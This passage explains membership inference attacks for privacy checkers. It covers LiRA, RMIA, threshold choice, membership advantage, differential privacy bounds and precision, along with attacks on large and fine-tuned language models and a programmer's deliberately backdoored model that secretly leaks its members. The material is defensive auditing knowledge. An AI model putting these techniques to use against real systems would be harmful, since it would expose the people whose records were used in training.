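Suppose the reference models give the rare patient's outcome an average probability of 67.5%. The target model's 80% is 1.19 times that. If 900 of 1,000 population records have a ratio of 1.19 or less, her score is 0.9 with γ set to 1. The target model and the reference models both give the easy patient's outcome 95%, so the ratio is 1.00 and the score might be about 0.5.

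RMIA is the better choice for an attacker who can train only a few shadow models. *A Critical Review* reports that RMIA's developers found LiRA little better than guessing with two shadow models. However, Jebreel and Sánchez report from earlier comparisons that neither RMIA nor other recent attacks outperform LiRA when more than 128 shadow models are used.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that an attack gives scores between 0 and 1 to 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The tester, who knows the true answers, can compare different thresholds:

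| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 600 | 400 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 450 | 200 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 1 | 0.029 |

The usual default threshold for a classifier is 0.5. This makes sense if the classifier learned from equal numbers of members and non-members, but it can be very inaccurate otherwise. If 70% of the rows are members and the outputs contain no information about membership, a classifier will tend to give every row a score of about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 flags every row as a member. For LiRA, the equivalent fixed threshold is a ratio of 1, which means choosing whichever of membership or non-membership better explains the output.

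The tester can also try every possible threshold and keep the one with the largest TPR minus FPR, here 0.6. Because this threshold is chosen after seeing the results, some of the attack's apparent success may be luck. As with the attack classifier, the tester should choose the threshold on one set of records and measure the result on another.

An attacker who wants to name individuals would rather miss some members than wrongly flag non-members, so they cap the false positive rate (FPR). In the example, a cap of 0.1% lets only one of the 1,000 non-members score above the threshold, which sets the threshold at 0.9. The attack then misses 97% of members, but 30 of the 31 people it flags are members.

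Finally, the threshold can differ from record to record. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), early attacks used one threshold for all records, and adjusting it for each record greatly improves them. Quantile regression sets a threshold for each record directly, while LiRA uses a single threshold on the ratio, which corresponds to a different confidence for each record. If the attacker requires a ratio of at least 20, they flag the unusual patient as a member once the target model's confidence in her outcome reaches 98.9%. For the typical patient, the confidence would have to exceed 99.9999%, so in practice the attacker never flags her.

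### Setting a threshold without the true answers

An outside attacker cannot draw up a table like the one above, because that requires knowing who the members are. The attacker can instead use a set of known non-members. Preen and Smith point out that attackers will almost always have some, either made-up records or their own. The attacker can cap the FPR by seeing how high these non-members score, but maximising TPR minus FPR also requires the scores of members.

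Shadow models supply examples of both members and non-members, because the attacker knows which records each one trained on. The attacker finds a threshold that separates the two groups on the shadow models and applies it to the target model. This assumes that the target model behaves like the shadow models, and Jebreel and Sánchez tested how well that assumption holds.

Each experiment used 256 models, and each model was the target in turn. The threshold for each target was the median of the thresholds that kept the false positive rate (FPR) at or below 0.001% on the other 255 models. On CIFAR-10 models trained with standard precautions against overfitting, the actual FPR averaged 0.033%, or 33 times the cap. The standard deviation was 0.466%, which suggests that a few very bad thresholds account for much of the average.

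These errors matter to an attacker who wants to be certain that a flagged record is a member. When Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold using the true membership labels for the target model, every record that LiRA flagged was a member. When they set it using shadow models, and one in ten of the tested records was a member, an average of 91% of the flagged records were members.

A trusted research environment (TRE) that sets the threshold using the true answers will therefore tend to overstate what an outsider could do with the same score. This errs on the side of caution, but it doesn't make up for a weak score. If the score doesn't distinguish unusual patients from typical ones, no single threshold will help.

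### LiRA on models that do not overfit

The 2021 results for LiRA came from models that were much more confident about their training data than about new data. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the attack on models with better training. This time they set the thresholds with the true answers, to give LiRA its best chance. The results for CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%, were:

| Training of the target model | Accuracy on new photographs | Members caught |
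|---|---|---|
| Settings from the 2021 study | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a model already trained on other photographs | 97.0% | 0.5% |

The models that leaked least were also the most accurate, whereas Carlini and colleagues had found that more accurate models tended to be easier to attack. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk. On Purchase-100, a table of shopping records and the closest of the datasets to what a TRE holds, measures against overfitting reduced the share of members the attack identified from 4.5% to 0.8%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 94.9% to 93.2%.

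Jebreel and Sánchez found that the ratio of a model's average loss on new data to its average loss on training data was a better warning sign. For the three CIFAR-10 models, this ratio fell from 71 to 1.9 and then to 1.4. A TRE can calculate it in minutes from the training and held-out records, before running any attack. But because the ratio compares averages, it could easily miss a handful of exposed patients.

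LiRA is not very consistent in which patients it flags. When Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole procedure with new random choices in training, very strict thresholds flagged substantially different sets of records, although the ranking of records by score was more stable. A checker who wants to know which patients are most exposed should therefore not rely on the list of flagged records from a single run.

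### What the attacks cost

The number of extra models accounts for most of the cost. The figures for shadow and reference models below come from *A Critical Review*:

| Attack | Basis of the score | Extra models |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or loss | The target model's output for the record | None |
| Classifier trained on shadow models (2017) | Resemblance to the outputs of known members | 10 to 100, plus the attack classifiers |
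| LiRA | The same record in models trained with and without it | 32 to 256 |
| Quantile regression | Confidence of similar non-members | No shadow models, but one or more regression models |
| RMIA | Comparison with records from the population | 1 to 4 |

LiRA usually uses 50 to 100 shadow models, which is sensible because Carlini and colleagues found that the attack weakens quickly with fewer than 64 and gains little from more. The attacker can use the same shadow models for every record, so testing 10,000 patients requires no more training than testing ten. Each of the CIFAR-10 models took six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours.

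*A Critical Review* classifies eight of the 13 attacks it covers as computationally demanding, and argues that an attack is disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target model. This objection is fair for large neural networks, but not for small decision trees. The problem remains unsolved for large models, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (September 2026) still calls retraining the main obstacle to routine privacy checks.

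### Large language models

For language models, researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Many of the early tests that produced impressive results were faulty. One widely used benchmark took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, so attacks on it mostly detected the age of the text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, describe how other researchers trained a simple classifier on the words in the articles, without any access to the language model. It identified 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than any attack proposed on that benchmark.

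Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the order of the training data. They took a model from partway through its training and used text it had already been trained on as members and text it had not yet reached as non-members. Since the order was random, the two groups should be alike, and classifiers given only the text did no better than guessing at telling them apart. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

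None of those six methods uses shadow models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether that was why such attacks failed. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and attacked them with LiRA, which did better than RMIA in this setting. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest.

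Under normal conditions, the model trains on each text only once, among millions of others, so any one text has little effect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. These models are very small by late-2026 standards, and nobody has run the full LiRA attack on the largest commercial models, which would require training dozens of copies.

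Researchers with confidential records are more likely to fine-tune an existing language model (train it further on a small specialised dataset), which is riskier. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) describes an attack on two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in missing words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The attack hides the words that are hardest for the model to predict, and measures how much better the fine-tuned model restores them than the original model does. The mean AUC was 0.902 for one model and 0.942 for the other. The attack took three model runs per text, compared with 32 for an earlier attack that scored 0.819 and 0.851.

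Without the original model for comparison, the AUCs fell to 0.609 and 0.638. The original model serves much the same purpose as LiRA's shadow models trained without the record, and the attacker can obtain it without training anything if the researchers started from a public model.

An attacker may not need the model's probabilities. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned records into multiple-choice questions and judged membership from the model's answers. The average AUC was 0.873 across six older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. That is far higher than anything Wang and colleagues measured on Pythia, but the studies used different models and data, so the gap does not show that quizzes work better.

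There is less evidence on health records. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found limited but measurable leakage from a clinical language model fine-tuned on electronic health records. It also cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models were most vulnerable when the members and non-members differed. The same kind of difference spoiled the Wikipedia benchmark, so part of the apparent vulnerability may come from the test rather than the model. A TRE testing a fine-tuned model should therefore check that a classifier cannot distinguish the two groups using only the text.

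## What membership advantage measures

Membership advantage measures an attacker's success in a guessing game that Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) set out in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. Researchers have used the measure widely since then, and Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024) call it the standard one for membership attacks. However, the game differs in a few ways from the simulation that a trusted research environment (TRE) runs, and documents vary in how they calculate the advantage.

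### The membership experiment

Yeom and colleagues call the game the membership experiment. With a referee to run it, it has five steps:

1. The referee draws a random sample of n records from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The referee tosses a fair coin and hides the result.
3. If the coin shows heads, the referee picks a record at random from the training sample. If it shows tails, the referee picks one at random from the whole population.
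4. The attacker receives the record, including the true outcome, and access to the model. The attacker also knows n and the make-up of the population.
5. The attacker guesses "member" (heads) or "non-member" (tails).

The training sample is itself a random draw from the population, so before anyone looks at the model, the record is equally likely to appear after heads or tails. The record alone therefore doesn't help in guessing the coin flip, and any success rate above 50% has to come from the model. A simulation has this property only if its held-out records come from the same source as the training data.

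After tails, the referee occasionally picks someone who is in the training sample. An attacker who recognises the person and guesses "member" is marked wrong. If the sample contains 1,000 of 100,000 people, this happens in about 1% of the tails rounds, so even a perfect attacker scores only 0.99. Yeom and colleagues allow this overlap so that the attacker gains nothing from knowing which records were likely to enter the sample. A TRE uses only records outside the training data as non-members, so a perfect attack on its model scores 1. The difference is negligible unless the training data covers a large part of the population, as it might for a national register of a rare disease.

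### From right guesses to TPR minus FPR

Membership advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1. An attacker who guesses at random is right half the time and scores 0. One who is always right scores 1, and one who is always wrong scores −1.

*Mace* (Xu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar game in which the attacker gains 1 for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. If an attacker bets £1 at even odds on every guess, their average winnings per guess, in pounds, equal the membership advantage.

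The other formula, the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR), follows in two lines. In half of the rounds the record comes from the training sample, and the attacker is right with probability TPR. In the other half it comes from the population, and the attacker is right with probability 1 − FPR. So

Pr(right) = ½ × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR),

and therefore

2 × Pr(right) − 1 = TPR + (1 − FPR) − 1 = TPR − FPR.

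The earlier attack that flagged 600 of 1,000 members and 400 of 1,000 non-members was right about 1,200 of 2,000 records, an accuracy of 60%. Doubling the accuracy and subtracting 1 gives an advantage of 0.2, as does subtracting the false positive rate (0.4) from the true positive rate (0.6), so the bettor would win 20p per guess on average.

It is easy to misread 0.2 as the share of people whom the attack exposes. Three very different attacks have this advantage:

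| Members flagged (of 1,000) | Non-members flagged (of 1,000) | Accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0 | 60% | 0.2 |

The third attack is the most worrying for the people it flags, because all 200 of them are members, whereas a large share of the people flagged by the first two attacks are non-members. A checker therefore needs the TPR and FPR as well as the difference between them.

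### The link to overfitting

The simplest attack flags a record as a member whenever the model predicts its outcome correctly. Its TPR is therefore the model's training accuracy, and its FPR is the model's test accuracy. The advantage is the difference between the two. If a model of any type has 100% accuracy on its training data and 80% on new data, the attack has an advantage of 0.2.

Yeom and colleagues prove a more general version for any measure of error with an upper limit. The attacker divides the model's error on the record by that limit and guesses "non-member" with the resulting probability. The advantage is the gap between the average error on new records and on training records, divided by the limit. The simplest attack is the special case in which the error is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

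They also cover models that predict a quantity, such as the length of a hospital stay, if the errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors have a standard deviation of one day for training patients and two days for new ones, the attacker does best by flagging everyone whose prediction is within about 1.36 days of the truth. This catches 82.6% of members and wrongly flags 50.3% of non-members, so the advantage is 0.32. If the standard deviation is only 10% larger for new patients, the advantage falls to 0.05.

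In experiments on deep neural networks, a simple attack of this kind did almost as well as a slightly earlier, more elaborate attack that needed much more computation and background knowledge.

A TRE can use the gap as a minimum, which Preen and Smith describe as a lower bound on disclosure risk. If the attack software reports an advantage well below the gap, the software has missed this simple attack, as can happen with the decision tree that has one patient per leaf.

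### Leaks without overfitting

A large gap in accuracy or average confidence between members and non-members is enough to leak membership, but a model can also leak without one. Suppose a model gives the true outcome a probability of 80% for every member, and 70% for half of the non-members and 90% for the other half. It predicts every outcome correctly, and its average confidence is 80% in both groups, so there is no gap in either measure. But an attacker who labels as members only the people with a probability of 80% is always right and has an advantage of 1.

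That model is artificial, but it shows the flaw in relying on the gap: two groups can have the same average and still look quite different. Yeom and colleagues go further and show how a dishonest programmer could build a model that reveals its members on purpose while performing normally:

1. For each training record, the programmer uses a secret key to turn the record into a meaningless input and to choose an arbitrary answer for it.
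2. The programmer adds these inputs and answers to the training data, and the model learns them along with the real task.
3. An attacker with the key scrambles a person's record in the same way, sends the result to the model and checks whether the answer matches.

If the model has only two possible answers, a non-member's answer will match by chance half the time, so the programmer repeats the trick with several keys. With ten keys, a non-member matches on all of them about once in 1,024 attempts, so the advantage is about 0.999. Yeom and colleagues trained deep neural networks this way. The attacker could recover membership, and the networks lost very little accuracy.

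The accuracy check would not detect such a model. A worst-case attack might well miss it too, because it uses only the model's outputs for real records and never sends the scrambled inputs. A checker who reads the training code is more likely to notice the extra records. Deliberate sabotage is unlikely when a TRE has vetted its researchers, but the example shows that a model can generalise well and still be unsafe.

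### The limit from differential privacy

The accuracy gap gives a minimum for the best attack's advantage, and differential privacy gives a maximum. A training method is ε-differentially private if replacing one person's record in the training data with another's never makes any set of possible results more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means stronger protection and usually more noise. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.72.

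An attacker's guess depends on the trained model, so the same factor limits the guess. The attacker can flag a person at most e^ε times as often when her record is in the training data as when it is not:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR.

Subtracting the FPR from both sides gives TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) × FPR. The FPR is at most 1, so the advantage is at most e^ε − 1, which is the bound that Yeom and colleagues prove. This bound reaches 1 when ε is ln 2, or about 0.69. For larger ε the bound is useless, because no attack can have an advantage above 1.

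A better bound comes from applying the guarantee to "non-member" guesses as well:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR).

Adding the two inequalities, and writing A for the advantage TPR − FPR, gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε × (1 − A). Rearranged, this is

A ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

This bound is always below 1, so it remains informative for longer:

| ε | First bound, e^ε − 1 | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
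| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | No limit | 0.46 |
| 2 | No limit | 0.76 |
| 10 | No limit | 0.9999 |

Many practical methods give a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a small extra probability δ in each comparison. The tighter bound then becomes (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1). If δ is one in 100,000, the change is negligible. Some software calculates ε for adding or removing a record instead of swapping one, which can cause a larger error. A swap is one removal and one addition, so the ε in these formulas may need to be twice the software's value.

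DARE UK's example file of safety rules requires a setting called "eps" to be at least 10 for the differentially private support vector classifier. If that setting is ε, the rule is backwards, because it forbids stronger protection and permits only levels at which the guarantee is practically empty (see the last row of the table).

Unlike a simulation, the bound covers every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. But it is often far above what real attacks achieve, because it has to hold for any dataset and for the best conceivable attacker. An owner who adds enough noise to lower the bound to an acceptable level may therefore lose more accuracy than necessary.

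One response, described in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024), is to choose the amount of noise so that no attack can exceed a chosen TPR at an FPR of 1%, 5% or 10%. The paper's experiments measured the remaining accuracy of an image classifier and of a language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. This kind of limit is easier to interpret than a value of ε when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

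### Three ways to calculate the advantage

In the previous section, one set of attack scores gave a TPR minus FPR of 0.200 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.250 at a threshold of 0.6. Which of these is the membership advantage depends on the document:

| Source | Calculation | Result for that attack |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | TPR − FPR for the attacker's actual guesses | 0.20 with the threshold at 0.5 |
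| DARE UK | Absolute value of TPR − FPR at one threshold | 0.20 with the threshold at 0.5 |
| Preen and Smith | Largest difference over all thresholds | 0.25 |

The signed and absolute advantages differ only when an attack does worse than guessing. If it flags 40% of members and 60% of non-members, the signed advantage is −0.2 and the absolute advantage is 0.2. The signed figure is more informative because the classifier in a worst-case attack has already learned from labelled records which outputs suggest membership. If it then does slightly worse than guessing on the test records, the most likely explanation is chance, and the absolute value makes that look like evidence of a leak. DARE UK's choice of the absolute value makes sense if the attack is reliably wrong, since an attacker who knew this could reverse every guess.

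Two slips in the documents could mislead a checker. Preen and Smith define the advantage as "Maximum FPR minus TPR". Unless they take the absolute value, which they don't specify, this would give 0 to an attack that beats guessing at every threshold, so the order is presumably a mistake. DARE UK gives the right formula in its explanations for TRE staff, but describes the advantage as an attacker's ability to infer a missing feature of a record. That is attribute advantage, which Yeom and colleagues define separately from membership advantage in the same paper.

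It is unclear which calculation SACRO-ML now uses. Its older documentation cites the definition by Yeom and colleagues and notes that Google's TensorFlow Privacy library also implements it, but does not mention an absolute value or a maximum. The package page for version 2.0.1 does not describe the calculation.

A checker can tell how the package calculates membership advantage from the results, because they include the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). If the advantage in a single repetition is larger than the size of the difference between the two rates, the package is searching over thresholds. If it equals the size of the difference and is positive even when the FPR is larger, the package is taking the absolute value. The checker has to compare individual repetitions because an average of absolute values can exceed the absolute value of the average.

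### The maximum as a distance between two distributions

The version that searches over thresholds is a familiar quantity in statistics. Let F_in(τ) be the share of members who score τ or less, and F_out(τ) the same share for non-members. An attacker with threshold τ flags everyone who scores more, so

TPR = 1 − F_in(τ) and FPR = 1 − F_out(τ),

and

TPR − FPR = F_out(τ) − F_in(τ).

On a graph of F_in and F_out, the advantage at any threshold is the vertical gap between the two curves. The largest gap in either direction is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. In the example, 55% of members and 80% of non-members score 0.6 or less, so the gap is 0.25, the largest of the three in the table.

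The maximum depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether the tester uses the ratio from the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) or its logarithm. The test also gives a standard p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. The p-value is valid only if the attack has not trained on the records it is scoring and the records are independent. Records of several admissions by the same patient would not be independent.

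### What chance produces

An attack that learns nothing about membership rarely gives an advantage of exactly 0, because members and non-members receive slightly different scores by luck. The size of the effect depends on the calculation. With 100 members, 100 non-members and completely random scores, the expected results are:

| Calculation | Average by chance | Reached about one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
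| TPR − FPR at one fixed threshold | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Absolute value at one fixed threshold | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Largest TPR − FPR over all thresholds | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Largest absolute difference over all thresholds | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The first two rows assume a threshold that flags about half of the records. The figures rise down the table because each calculation allows more ways for chance to produce a high advantage. Taking the absolute value turns a negative advantage into a positive one, and searching over thresholds keeps the highest result. Whether an advantage of 0.12 is unusual could therefore depend on how a report calculated it.

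Halving these figures takes four times as many records. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the largest absolute difference averages about 0.04 by chance and reaches 0.06 about one time in 20. The 0.25 in the example is far above both values.

Membership advantage is harder to judge on small datasets. If a TRE held back 20% of the 1,177 heart failure patients, SACRO-ML's default settings would test the worst-case attack on only about 188 members and 47 non-members. If the package reports the largest absolute difference, random scores would give about 0.14 on average and 0.22 or more about one time in 20, so a real but modest leak could easily go unnoticed.

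Repeating the attack ten times doesn't remove this bias. Signed results would fall on both sides of 0 and tend to cancel out, but absolute values and maximums are all positive, so their average is too. The report-writing code from AI-SDC, the group that develops SACRO-ML, prints the mean, variance, minimum and maximum over the repetitions, but a small variance doesn't mean that the mean is free of this bias.

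It is better to compare the membership advantage with the package's baseline runs on artificial predictions. These runs are especially important for the advantage because the report text mentions p-values only for two other metrics, AUC and frequency difference (FDIF). The default number of baseline experiments in the older SACRO-ML documentation is one. More would give a steadier comparison and take little computation, because they need no new target model.

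### Limits of a single figure

Membership advantage depends on the attack as well as the model. In the employment agency example, an attacker who uses the distance of the insolvency model's predicted probability from 50% as the score has an advantage of 1. An attacker who uses the predicted probability itself has an advantage of at most 0.67 against the same model.

Xu and colleagues try to remove this dependence by defining an optimal membership advantage, the highest that any attacker could achieve with a given kind of access. The best attacker would guess "member" or "non-member" according to which is more probable given the model's output. A tester has to estimate those probabilities from samples, which is difficult when the outputs are complex. The optimum may also be higher for an attacker who can see more of the model. A measured advantage, once the tester has allowed for chance, is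 therefore a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

The advantage is also an average over people. If an attack identifies ten of 1,000 members with certainty and flags no one else, its advantage is 0.01, although those ten people have lost their privacy completely. The older SACRO-ML documentation includes a similar warning about an attack that classifies 5% of records as members and another 5% as non-members with certainty, but provides no information about the remaining 90%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, and random guesses for the 90%, the advantage is only 0.1. FDIF, which compares the highest-scored records with the lowest-scored, would detect this attack more easily.

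Xu and colleagues also estimate the risk to each individual, so that an owner can find the most exposed people and consider retraining the model without them.

The third limitation is that the fair coin makes half of the records members. Xu and colleagues note that members are usually a much smaller share in practice, and their version of the game allows any share. If 1% of the records are members, an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right 99% of the time but has learned nothing. Twice the accuracy minus 1 is then 0.98, while TPR minus FPR is 0. The two formulas agree for every attack only when the groups are the same size, so a tester should use TPR minus FPR when they are not. Even then, the advantage does not give the probability that a flagged person is a member, which also depends on the share of members.

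The membership experiment draws a new training sample every time, so the theoretical advantage is an average over all the models that the training method might produce. Before release, a TRE rightly tests one model, but the result may not apply to the same method on other data. DARE UK compared the lowest and highest advantage for each combination of settings across several health datasets, and found many combinations that looked safe on one dataset and highly unsafe on another.

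The differential privacy bound applies to the average advantage over training runs, so one model with a measured advantage slightly above the bound does not prove that the guarantee has failed. Testing the guarantee would require training the model many times.

Preen and Smith come closer to the theory by randomly dividing the data ten times, attacking a newly trained model each time and averaging the results. The average is good for comparing settings but poor for judging a particular model. If nine models had an advantage of 0.05 and the tenth had 0.3, the average would be 0.075, but a TRE about to release the tenth would need to know about the 0.3.

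## From attack success to a disclosure about a person

When an attack flags someone as a member, a reviewer is most likely to ask how probable it is that the person's record was in the training data. This probability is the attack's precision, the share of flagged records that are members, and membership advantage doesn't measure it. Precision depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate, which is the share of members among the people the attacker tests. DARE UK calls the base rate A.

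### Precision and the base rate

Members make up a share A of the tested records, and the attack flags a share TPR of them, so correctly flagged members are A × TPR of all the tested records. Non-members make up the other 1 − A, and the attack wrongly flags a share FPR of them, which adds (1 − A) × FPR. Dividing the correctly flagged records by all the flagged records gives

precision = A × TPR / (A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR).

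The earlier attack had a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. If half of the tested people are members, its precision is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. If only 1% are members, its precision is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.396), or 1.5%. An attack with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 is much better at distinguishing members from non-members, but at a base rate of 1% its precision is only 4%. DARE UK uses the same three examples in its explanations for TRE staff, but prints precisions of 0.54 and 0.01 for the first two, where its own formula gives 0.60 and 0.015.

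The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

odds that a flagged person is a member = A / (1 − A) × TPR / FPR.

At a base rate of 1%, the odds of membership before the attack are 1 to 99. If the attack has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, a positive result multiplies those odds by 1.5, which raises the probability of membership only to about 1.5%.

### Equal advantage, unequal danger

Advantage is the difference between the TPR and the FPR, but precision depends on their ratio. Attacks with the same advantage can therefore have very different precision. All four of these have an advantage of 0.2:

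| TPR | FPR | Precision at A = 50% | At A = 10% | At A = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.400 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.300 | 0.100 | 75% | 25% | 2.9% |
| 0.210 | 0.010 | 95% | 70% | 17% |
| 0.201 | 0.001 | 99.5% | 96% | 67% |

The top-row attack catches three times as many members as the bottom-row attack. But at a base rate of 1%, nearly everyone it flags is a non-member, while two thirds of the people the bottom-row attack flags are members. A report that gives only the advantage omits this difference.

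Early studies often did not report how frequently their attacks wrongly flagged non-members as members. Rezaei and Liu (2020) objected to this omission in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*. They argued that a high rate of false alarms makes an attack impractical, because most people an attacker might test are non-members.

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, proposed reporting precision alongside the advantage. In their example of an epidemic, the members are patients admitted to a hospital with symptoms and the non-members are everyone else in the city. They calculated that under differential privacy with ε at 5, an FPR of 1% and 100 non-members for each member, the advantage could be as high as 0.98, yet only about half of the people flagged would be members. They conclude that the advantage grossly overestimates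 the threat here. That is true for an attacker who needs certainty, but being flagged still raises the chance that a person is a member from about 1% to about 50%.

The same study found in its experiments that a low base rate does not always protect people. On a table of shopping records, an attack based on the model's loss had an advantage of 0.62 and a precision of 73% with equal numbers of members and non-members. With ten non-members for each member, the same error rates would give a precision of 21%.

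Jayaraman and colleagues then tried an attack that repeatedly adds a little random noise to a record and counts how often the loss rises. Training tends to leave members near a low point of the loss, so almost any small change to a member's record raises it. They combined this count with limits on the loss and set the thresholds for the highest precision. The combined attack had a precision of 98% with equal numbers of members and non-members, and 97.5% with ten non-members for each member. On news articles, the same change in ratio lowered its precision from 100% to 93%. Both target models overfitted badly, with perfect accuracy on their training data and 71% and 84% on new records.

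Precision is lower on better models. Jebreel and Sánchez tested the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) on well-trained image classifiers, using thresholds from shadow models. Average precision was 91% at a base rate of 10%, but 67% at a base rate of 1%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. An attacker could therefore be nearly always right about one model and mostly wrong about the next, without knowing which.

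Attackers can also aim for precision directly. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes an attack designed to limit the share of non-members among flagged records. The attack estimates how likely each record is to be a non-member, adjusts the estimates, and flags only records that pass a significance level chosen in advance.

### Choosing the base rate

DARE UK suggests setting A to the share of the population whose records were used in training, and expects A to be very small in most real attacks. If the training data cover 1,000 of the 100,000 adults in a district, A is 1%. This choice of A suits an attacker who works through a list of everyone in the district without knowing who might be in the data.

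An attacker who knows more can start from a shorter list. Suppose the researchers' publication names the hospital and the year, the hospital admitted 5,000 adults that year, and the attacker knows a neighbour was one of them. A is now 20%. With the model and attacks unchanged, precision for people on this list is 27% for the attack with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, and 98% for the attack with a TPR of 0.201 and an FPR of 0.001.

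The base rate can be specific to one person. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) defines it as the attacker's belief, before seeing the output, that the target is in the data. If the attacker already thinks someone is as likely as not to be a member, A is 50%, and the weaker attack raises the attacker's belief to 60%.

An attack's precision means little without the base rate, because only the amount by which precision exceeds the base rate comes from the model. If precision is 60% and the base rate is 50%, the model contributes only ten percentage points. At a base rate of 90%, an attack that flags people at random has a precision of 90% and reveals nothing.

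This affects the precision that attack software reports, because the software calculates it from the test records. In the earlier example of 1,177 heart failure patients, about 80% of the test records would belong to members, so an attack that flagged everyone would score about 80% because of how the trusted research environment (TRE) divided its data. A checker should instead put the TPR and FPR into the formula with a realistic value of A. Jebreel and Sánchez recommend trying several plausible values when the true one is unknown, as it usually is.

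The formula also uses average error rates, which may not fit a particular person. For LiRA, the record's own likelihood ratio can replace TPR / FPR in the odds. The patient with the unusual history had a ratio of about 20. If her probability of being a member was 1% before the attack, it is about 17% afterwards, and if it was 50%, it is about 95%. For the typical patient, whose ratio was 1, the probability stays the same.

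### What true membership reveals

Even when the attack is right, the harm depends on what membership implies about the person. In an example invented by DARE UK, a model predicts whether a cancer drug will work for a patient, based on the patient's other conditions. The training data include a famous Member of Parliament (MP) who lives near the hospital. The public already knows that he is a 62-year-old smoker who is overweight, diabetic and asthmatic, with slightly high blood pressure. Nobody outside the hospital knows that he has had cancer.

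The attacker trains a shadow model on fictional patients, uses its outputs to train an attack classifier, and applies that classifier to the real model's prediction for the MP. The classifier gives a 92% probability that he was in the study. Everyone in the study had cancer, so if he was in it, he had cancer.

Like any other precision, the 92% has to be adjusted for the base rate. If the attack classifier was trained on equal numbers of members and non-members, the 92% applies only at a base rate of 50%. For an MP picked from a population in which 1% of people were in the study, the same evidence gives a probability of about 10%. That is far from proof, but it is ten times the probability before the attack, and a newspaper might consider it worth investigating.

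*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) argues that membership tests do not meaningfully measure privacy loss. If a model's training data contain only people with lung cancer, the non-members in the test come from the same population and have lung cancer too. Telling the two groups apart reveals only who was randomly selected for training, which is not sensitive.

This is a fair description of the test, but not of the attacker's position. The attacker does not know whether the MP has cancer, so learning that he was in the data would be new information. The objection does expose a difference between the simulation and a real attack. The simulation's FPR comes from held-out cancer patients, whereas most of the people an outsider might test are healthy, and the attack may flag them more or less often. A TRE cannot remove this difference by adding healthy people to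 the non-members, because the attack could then succeed by detecting who has cancer rather than who was in the training data. Any precision calculated for the general population therefore depends on an untested assumption about how the model responds to data from people unlike those it was trained on.

At the other extreme, the training data cover a whole population. If they are a complete national census, everybody already knows that the MP is in them, so a perfect membership attack reveals nothing new. Most datasets lie between these extremes. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) points out that inferring membership can also be a first step towards a further attack that reveals other facts about the person.

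### The case that membership attacks are a weak threat

The census is one half of an argument that Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) call the membership paradox in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*. If the data cover everyone, as a census does, membership is already known. Otherwise, someone outside the data may share the target's known characteristics, so the target can plausibly deny being included. In the MP's case, another overweight 62-year-old smoker with diabetes and asthma might live nearby, and the attacker could not be certain whose record the model was trained on.

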